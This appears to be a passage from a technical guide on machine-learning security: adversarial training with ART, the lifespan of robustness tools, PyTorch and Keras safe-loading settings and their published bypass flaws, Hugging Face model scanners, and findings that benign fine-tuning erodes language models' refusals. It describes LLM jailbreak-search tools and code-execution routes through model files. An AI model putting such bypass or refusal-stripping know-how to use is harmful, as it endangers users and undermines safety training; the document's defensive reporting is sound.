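The wrapper gives every model the same functions, whichever framework it comes from. Nicolae and colleagues list `predict`, which returns the model's outputs, `fit`, which trains it, and `loss_gradient`, which returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attack such as PGD calls `loss_gradient` at each step, so it needs no PyTorch-specific code. The `clip_values` setting specifies the permitted range of pixel values.

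The wrapper can also rescale the images by subtracting one number and dividing by another before passing them to the network. This is safer than rescaling them before they reach the wrapper, because the attack limit still applies to the original pixel values.

**Attack and limits.** The second step sets the threat model. ART's default limit for PGD is 0.3, the usual choice for handwritten digits. On a photograph, that would let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 76 of the 255 brightness steps, more than nine times the limit in the code above.

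When ART trains a model adversarially, the `ratio` setting is the share of each batch that it replaces with attacked images. The default is 0.5, so a developer who wants the ordinary form of adversarial training, in which every image is attacked, has to set it to 1. The attack must also use the wrapped classifier being trained. Otherwise, ART makes the attacked images once at the start and doesn't update them as the weights change.

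Passing the images as arrays disables the random shifts and flips in the original script. To keep them, the developer can give ART a data generator instead. Training takes about as much computation as the handwritten loop, since ART performs the same attack steps.

The last step tests the network with AutoAttack, which was not used in training. ART's version differs slightly from the original in using DeepFool, an older method, as its third attack. The result is still useful, but a developer who wants to compare it with RobustBench's figures should run the original program.

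After these steps, `model` is an ordinary PyTorch network with new weights, and it runs without ART. But defences that process each input, such as JPEG compression, protect a deployed model only if the program that serves it also applies them.

ART can also expose a computer to the other kind of attack, through a malicious model file. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in a part of ART that tests models in Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on a cluster. This part loads model files without PyTorch's restricted mode, so an attacker who can substitute a file can run code on the machine running the test. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, the latest release in June 2026, and Red Hat (2026) listed no fixed version in July. The code above does not use that part of ART.

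### What the framework makers publish

Google released Neural Structured Learning, an add-on for TensorFlow, in 2019. One part of it wraps a Keras model so that `fit` trains on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. It minimises

J(θ, x, y) + λ · J(θ, x′, y)

where x′ is the attacked version of x and λ sets how much the attack counts. After wrapping the model, the developer compiles it and calls `fit` almost as usual, so the wrapper shows that a framework maker can offer adversarial training with very little extra work for the user.

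However, its defaults offer little protection. The default λ of 0.2 gives attacked inputs one-sixth of the total weight. The default attack takes a single step with a Euclidean length of 0.001, which is 1/500 of the limit RobustBench uses for that kind of change. A developer who wraps an image classifier with these settings adds adversarial training, but only against very weak attacks.

Google released version 1.4.0 of the add-on in 2022, before Keras 3, a major rewrite that TensorFlow later adopted as its default. Anyone using version 1.4.0 today may need to install an older Keras alongside it.

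Two Chinese frameworks have companion security libraries. Huawei's MindSpore has MindSpore Armour, which offers attacks, adversarial training and tests of whether a model leaks its training data. Baidu's PaddlePaddle has PaddleSleeve, which includes a version of Baidu's attack library AdvBox. Owotogbe and colleagues count 12 attacks and five defences in the main AdvBox project, whose last code change was in 2022. Developers could easily confuse these tools with the Paddle-Adversarial-Toolbox, written by a single contributor in 2021, which contains four attacks and no defence.

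The official tutorials mostly teach attacks. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial and TensorFlow's FGSM tutorial each show how to fool a trained network, but neither trains a network to resist attacks. The PyTorch tutorial dates from 2018 but was updated in 2022 or later, since it loads its network in a restricted mode that PyTorch introduced in 2022. Captum, Meta's library for explaining what PyTorch models do, also includes FGSM and PGD as attacks.

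TensorFlow's site has a tutorial on defence that uses the wrapper in Neural Structured Learning, an add-on whose 1.4.0 release is four years old. Optax, the optimiser library that many JAX users install, has an example that trains an image classifier on inputs attacked with PGD. Google DeepMind still develops Optax, so this example is more likely to run as written than the TensorFlow tutorial.

A PyTorch user who follows the official tutorial learns that the network is easy to fool, but has to look elsewhere for a way to defend it.

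### Which tools are still active

Owotogbe and colleagues studied how long robustness tools last after their release. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and searched GitHub for others using 43 terms. The search returned 334 candidates, of which they kept 17, for a total of 28 tools.

They then recorded each project's status on 21 January 2026. A project was active if its main branch, the central copy of its code, had received at least one commit (a saved change) in the previous 180 days, or since 25 July 2025. It was inactive if it had received none, and archived if its owner had made it read-only. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived.

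These are the active five:

| Tool | What it attacks | Attacks | Defences | First commit | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Many kinds of model | 74 | 37 | 2017 | 109 |
| SecML-Malware | Detectors of Windows malware | 15 | 0 | 2019 | 6 |
| SecML-Torch | PyTorch networks | 5 | 0 | 2023 | 10 |
| LLMart | Language models | 6 | 0 | 2024 | 4 |
| ASTRA-RL | Language models | 3 | 0 | 2025 | 7 |

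ART is the only one of the five with any defences. Thirteen of the 28 tools offer at least one defence, but the 12 other than ART are inactive, so ART is the only choice on this list for a developer who wants a packaged defence from an active project.

CleverHans was inactive despite having more than 6,400 GitHub stars. Stars mostly measure past interest, because they accumulate and few people remove them. Nearly half of CleverHans's stars date from before 2019, and it gained 221 in 2025, when ART gained 837. PromptBench gained 1,386 in 2023, more than any other tool in any year from 2019 to 2025, but was read-only by January 2026.

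Owotogbe and colleagues estimated how long a tool usually lasts with the Kaplan-Meier method, which accounts for tools that are still active and whose final lifespans are unknown. Excluding the archived tool, they estimated a median of 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years, from a project's first commit until it became inactive. About 30% of projects would still be active after five years.

Another passage in the same paper gives a median of 34.7 months. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the shorter one ends at the last commit and the longer one ends 180 days later, when the project counts as inactive. If so, a typical project receives changes for a little under three years.

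In the paper's table, 20 of the 28 tools came from universities, which may be one reason for the short lifespans. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on a research tool often slows once the researchers have published their paper or spent their grant. SecML-Torch could face this problem, since several European Union research grants have supported its development, according to PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* page.

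### What inactivity means

The number of active tools depends heavily on the 180-day limit. Six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack and DeepRobust, received their last commit in 2025, too early to count as active. With a one-year limit, the number of active tools would have been between five and 11.

A commit is also weak evidence of progress, because fixing a typo counts as much as adding a new attack. ART's latest release came out on 7 July 2025, before the 180 days began, so ART counts as active because of changes that developers who install the released version may not have. ART is also slow to close issues, taking 173 days on average.

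An inactive tool can still work. AutoAttack has received no commits since 2023 and counts as inactive, yet it remains RobustBench's standard test. Inactivity can even benefit a benchmark, because researchers can compare this year's results with those from 2021 only if the attack has stayed the same.

The danger is greater for a tool that depends closely on a changing framework. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the projects' issues and proposed changes for signs of maintenance and found 320 records matching "API" (the functions one program offers another) and 104 matching "deprecation" (the announcement that a function will be removed). Half of the closed API records took less than five days, but the average was 54 days because some took much longer. Without this maintenance, a library can fail after a PyTorch upgrade even though its attacks are still correct.

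Owotogbe and colleagues studied the projects' records, which don't show whether each tool runs with current frameworks. They advise users to check this before relying on an inactive tool. A developer can do this by installing the tool alongside the framework version in use and using it to attack a network whose robust accuracy is already known.

A library that runs without errors can still be out of date, because its attacks may be weaker than newer ones.

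### Downloads and actual use

The libraries' download counts do not track their stars or commits. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 27,716 downloads of ART over 30 days. ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, showed 13,827 downloads of Foolbox in a month. DepScope's *cleverhans* page showed 209 a week, or about 900 a month. CleverHans has the most stars of the three but by far the fewest downloads. Foolbox has about half as many downloads as ART, although its developers have largely stopped changing it.

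These figures count downloads, not users. ART's count includes automated systems that download the package again each time they test another program, and the three services may treat such traffic differently. ClickHouse's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed about 33,000 downloads a month in May 2025, so ART's downloads seem to have fallen slightly, but a difference between the two counters could explain the drop.

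Many users do not have the latest code either. Pepy.tech attributed only 62.8% of ART's downloads over the most recent quarter to version 1.20.1.

There is little evidence about how people use the libraries. ecosyste.ms lists 132 code repositories that depend on Foolbox, possibly with duplicates, but does not separate research projects from products. None of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' study knew of or used a ready-made defence, which suggests that many of the downloads come from researchers. However, the sample was small, and a company's private testing would not appear on GitHub.

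A developer could also easily misread DepScope's rating of CleverHans. DepScope labels the package "safe to use" but gives it 0 out of 25 for maintenance. It seems to apply the label because nobody has reported a vulnerability in the package. The label doesn't indicate whether a model that passes CleverHans's attacks is robust.

### Tools for language models

Most of these libraries were written when research on attacks focused on images. Owotogbe and colleagues list 13 of the 28 tools under deep-learning models in general, four under natural-language processing and three under large language models. Another, RobustVLM, is for models that combine images and text.

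The four natural-language tools, none of which was active, mainly attack text classifiers, for example by replacing words with synonyms until the model changes its label for a film review from negative to positive. Attacks on large language models usually have a different aim, such as making the model answer a request it should refuse. LLMart and ASTRA-RL search for text that makes a model produce output it should not. PromptBench is closer to the older tools. It makes small changes to a prompt, such as adding typing errors or substituting synonyms, and measures how much worse the model does at ordinary tasks. Together, these three tools include 16 attacks and no defences.

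ART is of limited help with text. Its documented attacks and defences are mostly for images, sound and video, and its adversarial training changes numerical inputs by small amounts. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel value by 8/255, because a program can only replace one word or piece of a word with another.

The list is incomplete, however, and the gaps matter most for language models. It omits Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, two open-source programs that send large numbers of hostile prompts to a model and record its responses. The search method may explain this, because Owotogbe and colleagues took their search terms from 11 older tools and looked at no more than ten results of each kind per term. They could easily have missed projects described in newer language. The list also leaves out Neural Structured Learning, MindSpore Armour and PaddleSleeve. The finding that five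 of 28 tools were active therefore applies only to this selection, and the share among all robustness tools could be higher or lower.

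## Loading a saved model: PyTorch's weights_only and Keras's safe_mode

The CIFAR-10 script ended by saving the network's weights to a file, which an attacker could alter to run code on the computer that loads it. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting and Keras's `safe_mode` setting limit what a file can do during loading. Both are on by default in current versions, so they protect many developers who have never heard of the danger, but researchers have found ways to bypass both.

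### How loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Python carries them out in order and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack. Most instructions create plain values such as numbers and lists. Others import a function or class by name, call one with arguments from the file, or change an existing object.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how the function calls get into the file. A class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and some arguments. When Python saves an object of that class, it writes the function's name and the arguments to the file. When it loads the file, it calls the function and uses the result as the rebuilt object. This harmless example shows the effect:

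```python
import pickle

class Note:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))

data = pickle.dumps(Note())
pickle.loads(data)      # prints the message
```

The last line only loads data, yet it prints the message. It would print it even on a computer without the `Note` class, because the saved data contain only the name of the `print` function and the text to print. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands. Inspecting the object after loading is too late because the function has already run.

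PyTorch needs pickle's ability to call functions even for ordinary models, because rebuilding a tensor requires a function call. A file from `torch.save` is normally a ZIP archive that stores the tensors' numbers separately from `data.pkl`, a pickle file with the instructions for rebuilding the tensors. The pickle file is the dangerous part, and it can be a tiny fraction of a large checkpoint.

Attackers have used this method on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Kellas and colleagues cite reports of pickle models that stole passwords or gave an outsider control of the computer. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project that found 91 malicious models on the site in three months. That is a small number on a site with over two million models, but one malicious file is enough to compromise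 a computer.

Pickle remains common, though less so among new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Much of the difference is probably due to the older repositories in Kellas and colleagues' sample. The 9.3% still included models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular one had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

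### What the restricted loader permits

PyTorch's developers added `weights_only` in version 1.13 (2022). With the setting on, `torch.load` replaces Python's pickle loader with one that never imports anything. When an instruction in the file names a function or class, this loader checks the name against a fixed list and stops with an error if the name isn't there.

PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load* limited the original allowlist to basic Python values (such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries) and PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage. It also restricted instructions that change existing objects. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the loader can append items only to lists and restore the internal state only of tensors, parameters and ordered dictionaries.

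These types are enough to load the weights from the earlier script, which saved a state dict, a dictionary that matches each layer's name with its tensors:

```python
model = models.resnet18(num_classes=10)
weights = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
model.load_state_dict(weights)
```

The first line builds the network from code the developer already has, and the file supplies only the weights. If the developer copies that code from the stranger who supplied the file, the danger returns. Digregorio and colleagues describe this as moving the problem of trust elsewhere. In their security policy, PyTorch's maintainers advise publishers to distribute weights and code separately, and tell users to check where the code came from.

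The restricted loader checks the types of objects in a file but does not test the network's predictions, so the weights of a backdoored or easily fooled network load without an error.

### How the default changed

For its first two years, PyTorch's restricted loader protected only developers who set `weights_only=True`. Version 2.4 added a warning that the default would change. In late 2024, the maintainers switched the default from `False` to `True` in the nightly builds, which are daily test versions, and the change reached the stable release in version 2.6.

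In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, Mikayla Gawarecki explained that the change was made because Python's pickle loader is "inherently unsafe": it can import and run arbitrary functions. Gawarecki gave the example of an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's large training runs, partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints. Those files came from inside the company, so loading only colleagues' files would not have helped.

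Gawarecki described the expected benefit as an incremental improvement in safety. The maintainers also knew that the change would break existing programs. The PyTorch 2.6 release announcement described it as an important security improvement that was not backward compatible.

The change had different effects on different files:

- State dicts of plain tensors loaded as before.
- Files containing a whole network object, which PyTorch had long advised against, failed to load.
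- Files containing NumPy arrays, customised tensors or certain other objects failed until the developer added the missing types to the permitted list.

When PyTorch's loader rejects a file, the error message lists two solutions, both meant only for files from a trusted source. The developer can set `weights_only=False`, which will probably work but can run arbitrary code, or add the missing function or class to the allowlist. Setting `weights_only=False` takes one small edit and fixes every missing type at once, so a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to choose it.

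Permitting more types takes more work and can be risky. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a page of the official documentation, describes a function that lists the names in a checkpoint that are not yet permitted. The function reads the file without running it and can miss types that appear only during loading, such as NumPy's number types. Even with a complete list, the developer has to judge whether an attacker could misuse each function on it.

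### How users responded

Kellas and colleagues measured how many shared models were incompatible with the restricted loader. They examined the functions and classes in 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle format. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function or class outside the permitted list. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

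The other 84.6% raised no such problem, so the new default could protect users of most of these models without disruption. However, libraries that load the 15.4% are under pressure to turn the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns off the restricted loader because its models need functions that PyTorch does not permit. A user who calls Flair's loading function therefore gets the dangerous behaviour without choosing it, even on a version of PyTorch where the protection is on by default.

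Other projects also turned off `weights_only` to keep their software working. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, a change to the Nix software collection, repaired a library for saving training progress by adding `weights_only=False` to its loading call. This may be reasonable for a program that reads back files it has just written, but the ByteDance incident is a reason for caution if other people can edit those files.

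Some developers moved in the other direction. In 2026, *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* switched two scripts in onnxruntime, a tool for running models, to the restricted loader. The scripts would then use it even on older versions of PyTorch where it was available but not the default. These examples don't show which response was more common.

Kellas and colleagues proposed a different solution, a loader called PickleBall that builds a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks everything else. In their test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. The restricted PyTorch loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. However, PickleBall's failures were concentrated in models for YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. Qin and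 colleagues point out that it rejected 36 of the 51 YOLO models. A developer who works with YOLO would therefore often face the same choice as before.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

The permitted list protects the computer only if the loader enforces it correctly. In April 2025, a public advisory described a flaw that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. OSV lists it under the public identifier CVE-2025-32434 as affecting PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw appears to have occurred because `torch.load` passed files in an older PyTorch format to another loader without the same restrictions.

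PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, and Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO models, told its users to upgrade in a *Community Notice*. Developers who had turned on the restricted loader in an older version had been exposed, even though they had followed the best advice available. The same release made `weights_only=True` the default, so anyone who put off upgrading because their old files would no longer load also went without the security fix. They could have upgraded and set `weights_only=False` only for the old files they trusted.

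Ji'an Zhou, who found that flaw, also found CVE-2026-24747, the memory-corruption flaw mentioned earlier, which the GitHub Advisory Database published in January 2026. The restricted loader did not properly check that certain instructions acted on the right type of object, or that the stated size of a tensor's data matched its actual size. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both gaps.

The two flaws affected every earlier version with a restricted mode:

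| PyTorch version | What `torch.load` does by default | Which of the two flaws affect the restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 and earlier | Runs any pickle instruction | No restricted mode |
| 1.13 to 2.3 | Runs any pickle instruction | Both |
| 2.4 and 2.5 | Runs any pickle instruction, with a warning | Both |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | Uses the restricted loader | CVE-2026-24747 |
| 2.10 and later | Uses the restricted loader | Neither |

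The maintainers had meanwhile become more cautious. Their security policy for version 2.6 described the restricted loader as secure "to our knowledge" and noted that the safetensors format, which stores only tensors, was safer. The 2.6 edition of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* listed no limits on the protection, but PyTorch's change history shows that Gawarecki added a list in October 2025, three months before the advisory on memory corruption.

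According to this list, the restricted loader does not stop files that exhaust the computer's resources, and memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also load without trouble and cause damage later. For example, it can contain a tensor of positions outside the available memory, and another part of the program may use them without checking.

The setting is still useful despite these flaws, because an attacker has to exploit one that the user's version still contains. Without the setting, the ordinary features of pickle are enough, as in the `print` example.

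### How Keras's safe_mode works

Keras's usual file format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive that contains the weights and a JSON description of the network. It does not rely on pickle. Unlike a PyTorch state dict, the archive normally contains enough information to rebuild the network, so the user does not have to supply its code.

This convenience causes a problem for networks with Lambda layers, which let a developer use almost any Python function as a layer. To rebuild such a layer, Keras may have to load Python code from the file. The developers added `safe_mode` in version 2.13 to block this, and it is on by default. The documentation describes it only as disallowing unsafe loading of Lambda layers.

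Digregorio and colleagues examined whether `safe_mode` and a similar protection in Skops worked. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. A Skops file also describes its model in JSON. Before loading the file, the user sees any types that Skops does not already trust and decides whether to allow them.

The researchers chose these two because both were advertised as more secure and could still load a complete model from one file. They read the source code by hand and found six vulnerabilities, each of which could let a malicious file run any code the attacker wanted.

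### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

The flaws had different causes, and the maintainers eventually fixed all of them:

| Where the flaw was | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, choice of layers (CVE-2025-1550) | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | Version 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules |
| Keras, Lambda layers (CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906) | A layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned `safe_mode` off | Keras checked the type of each imported object and blocked several internal functions |
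| Keras, HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905) | Keras ignored `safe_mode` for this older format | Version 3.11.3 applied the setting to HDF5 as well |
| Skops, object attributes (CVE-2025-54413) | The check covered the stated type but not the attribute that Skops would use | Version 0.12.0 checked both and showed the attribute to the user |
| Skops, operator functions (CVE-2025-54412) | The check included a module name that Skops then ignored | Version 0.12.0 required the correct module name |
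| Skops, model cards (CVE-2025-54886) | Skops switched to a pickle-based loader if a file was in another format | Version 0.13.0 required the user's permission |

The researchers counted the problem with Lambda layers as one flaw, but it received two CVE numbers. One covers unwanted file downloads, which a researcher at the security company JFrog found independently. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) lists this vulnerability as affecting Keras 3.0.0 to 3.10.0.

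Keras's trouble with Lambda layers shows that a safe list is hard to choose. After the maintainers limited imports mostly to Keras itself, the researchers found functions in Keras that an attacker could misuse. The maintainers then had to check individual objects as well as the modules they came from.

In the two Skops flaws involving types, a user could carefully check the list of names Skops showed for approval and still approve a dangerous file, because Skops used different information from the file when it loaded the model.

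The HDF5 and model-card flaws were simpler. Keras and skops each protected loading from their new format but not from an older one. With HDF5, a developer could explicitly set `safe_mode=True` and get no protection, warning or error. Skops chose its loader by the file's actual format, so a file with the right extension could still be loaded through the unprotected path. It is reasonable to keep old files usable, but a program that cannot apply a requested protection should stop with an error that explains why.

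Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot make loading secure by itself. JSON contains no executable code, yet Keras and Skops use the names in a JSON file to decide which Python objects to create. PyTorch's restricted loader uses the dangerous pickle format but permits only a few types. The risk depends mainly on how much a file can make its loader do. ONNX limits a network to a fixed set of mathematical operations, which gives an attacker fewer options, but it does not support every model and is less suitable for further training.

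Before this work, nobody had registered a CVE for `safe_mode` or the `.keras` format. The researchers found that Keras's developers had fixed a related problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory. A developer who searched the CVE database before these disclosures could have mistaken the lack of entries for evidence of safety, when few people may have looked for vulnerabilities.

### Whether safe_mode is a security boundary

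A security boundary is a barrier whose maintainers promise to treat any bypass as a vulnerability. When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 problem to Google's open-source security team, the team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It explained that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary because the earlier report about Lambda layers had led it to think the setting was not reliable enough.

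The security team argued that a truly safe mode for loading models is not possible in Python, and that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. The same position appears in TensorFlow's security policy. The team also suggested that `safe_mode` might be a poor name.

However, the security team said that it did not speak for the Keras team. The researchers then contacted the Keras maintainers, who accepted the report and extended `safe_mode` to HDF5 files. Google, which issues CVE numbers for its own projects, assigned one to the flaw. A developer who saw only the fix could reasonably conclude that `safe_mode` was a security boundary, contrary to what the security team's reply implied.

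Both responses are defensible. Fixing a bypass protects people who already rely on the setting, and the HDF5 bypass could clearly be fixed. But the security team had good reason to doubt that fixing individual bypasses would ever provide reliable protection, and two later flaws support that doubt.

OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes a type of layer in Keras 3.13.0 that loaded external TensorFlow models even with `safe_mode` on. Such a model could run an attacker's code when the user made predictions with it. A few months later, Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* described a mistake in version 3.14.0 that made some functions treat an unset `safe_mode` as off. The documented default was to block Lambda code, but developers who left the setting alone got no protection when they called these functions.

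### What Hugging Face's scanners detected

Many users rely on a scanner to check a file before they load it. Of the five model-sharing sites that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face had documented scanning. It labels each file with the most severe result from several tools. ClamAV checks for ordinary malware, PickleScan for suspicious pickle instructions, and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog for threats specific to models.

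With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a file exploiting each of the six flaws, several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded ordinary Keras models for comparison:

| Uploaded file | Final label |
|---|---|
| Keras, choice of layers | Unsafe |
| Keras, misuse of internal functions | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras, malicious HDF5 file | Unsafe |
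| Skops, object attributes | Safe |
| Skops, operator functions | Safe |
| Skops, model cards | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer in a `.keras` file | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, in either Keras format | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, in either Keras format | Safe |

The two malicious Skops files received a "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face itself introduced it. PickleScan reported that the files were not pickles, JFrog that they were not models, and Protect AI that it had found no issue. Hugging Face combined these results into a "Safe" label, but "Not scanned" would have been accurate because no tool had checked the files for this kind of attack.

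Protect AI and JFrog made the opposite error with the harmless Lambda layers, flagging them mainly because a Lambda layer was present. A user who often sees such warnings on harmless models may start ignoring the warnings.

This experiment covered only 11 files, too few to measure how often the scanners are wrong. In a larger test of pickle files by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). The 706 included 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" but Qin and colleagues counted as harmless.

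Scanners make these mistakes partly because they classify functions by name. The same Python function can rebuild part of a legitimate model or help an attacker, depending on how the file uses it. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, also checks how the file uses each function. On their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Independent tests against attackers who know how DITTO works would be more convincing.

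### How the settings affect users' confidence

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners to find out whether protective settings made people feel safer. They recruited participants through social media and direct contacts, without revealing that the survey was about security. They analysed answers only from the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared a model. Of these, 33 specialised in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields. The 53 participants rated their expertise in machine learning at 3.47 out of 5 on average.

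Each participant saw four short programs that loaded a shared model, two in Keras and two in PyTorch. Within each pair, the programs differed in whether the protective setting was on. Participants rated their comfort with each program from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort:

| Program | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83.0%) |
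| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

Both increases in comfort would be unlikely if the settings had no effect. The probability of differences at least this large would then be about 3 in a billion for Keras and 0.5% for PyTorch. Of the 53 participants, 39 (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

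The researchers interpret the results as evidence of misplaced trust. They note that, with `safe_mode` on, more than 90% of participants outside cybersecurity did not list code execution as a concern. Eight people were still worried about it, and four of them specialised in cybersecurity, so 40 of the other 44 participants (91%) were not.

Some of the added comfort was justified, however, because turning on either setting blocks the simplest attacks. Nobody can say what comfort score would be right given the remaining risk, so an average of 7.8 out of 10 does not by itself show overconfidence.

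The drop from 44 worried participants to eight is better evidence, because it suggests that many people thought `safe_mode` prevented code execution entirely, although the documentation promised only to block unsafe Lambda layers. But participants were giving reasons for discomfort, so those who felt comfortable may have had nothing to list. Participants could also have left out code execution because they thought it was unlikely, even if they knew it was possible.

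The design may also have exaggerated the contrast. Participants compared programs that differed mainly in one setting, which could have drawn their attention to it. In ordinary work, many would call the loading function without thinking about the setting. The percentages may not apply to practitioners in general, because the sample was 53 volunteers recruited partly through personal contacts.

The setting's name seems to matter. Digregorio and colleagues found a larger effect for `safe_mode` than for `weights_only`, but they also told participants that the restricted PyTorch program needed separate code for the network, which could have worried some of them. Comparing the two unprotected programs avoids that problem. Both could run any code in a malicious file, yet 44 people worried about the Keras program and only 28 about the PyTorch one. `safe_mode=False` sounds more like a warning than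 `weights_only=False`, which sounds like a choice about what to load. A reassuring name may therefore have a benefit, since it makes turning the protection off look dangerous. Greater familiarity with PyTorch could also explain the difference.

Unlike the Microsoft interviews, the survey measures how people react to a particular protective setting. It had no questions about adversarial examples, so it cannot show whether anyone thought `safe_mode` also made a network's predictions safer.

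### Why this default was easier to change

PyTorch's maintainers could make restricted loading the default because, unlike adversarial training, it has little downside for most users. Restricted loading doesn't change the network or its accuracy when the file is a state dict of plain tensors. If a file needs something outside the permitted list, loading stops with an error.

The maintainers could also choose an allowlist without knowing what each model was for, but they would need to know that to choose a perturbation limit. Almost nobody wants a file of weights to run system commands, so the same allowlist suits most developers.

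The new default can protect only those who install it. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads of Keras in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 fixed the flaw in its choice of layers. That version was downloaded most, but the next two were released in 2023 and had about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated systems probably account for some of these, but many computers were evidently still installing versions without the fix.

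The new default also does not help if another library turns it off. PyTorch partly remedies this with the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`. If a user sets it to 1, every call to `torch.load` uses the restricted loader, even where a library sets `weights_only=False`. Some models, including those from flair, will then fail to load, and the user can decide whether to trust each of them. The opposite variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, is weaker by design. It turns the protection off only where the program has not set `weights_only`, so it cannot override a developer who chose the restricted loader.

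## Fine-tuning a language model with standard libraries

Many developers take a language model that its maker has already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tune it on their own examples, such as customer-support chats. They cannot assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests afterward, even if every example is harmless. In published experiments, fine-tuning on harmless examples had effects ranging from a slight decrease in the share of harmful requests a model answered to an increase of more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the training method and its settings.

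### What the default trainers optimise

Hugging Face maintains two libraries for this work, both of which run on PyTorch. Transformers supplies language models and a general training program. TRL adds programs for particular methods, including `SFTTrainer` for supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of the desired text. A complete script can be very short:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
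from trl import SFTTrainer

chats = load_dataset("json", data_files="support_chats.jsonl", split="train")
trainer = SFTTrainer(model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct", train_dataset=chats)
trainer.train()
```

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation page for this program in TRL 1.12.0, gives the loss for one training text as

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the earlier tokens. Minimising L makes the target text more probable, which is the ordinary training objective applied to language. The formula has no term for refusals. Two versions of a model that predict the support chats equally well get the same loss, even if one refuses every request for help with a crime and the other refuses none.

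The trainer has more than 100 options, but none adds safety examples, penalises a drop in refusals or tests the model on harmful requests. Evaluation during training is off by default. The trainer still logs the training loss and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, but both can improve while the model stops refusing harmful requests.

A reply in *SFTTrainer Loss function*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, explains that the standard loss is part of the model's own code and that developers can override it. They can therefore add a safety term, but they have to write it themselves.

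### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. They used three benign public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images.

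The researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares of answers that received a 5:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
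| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model's starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

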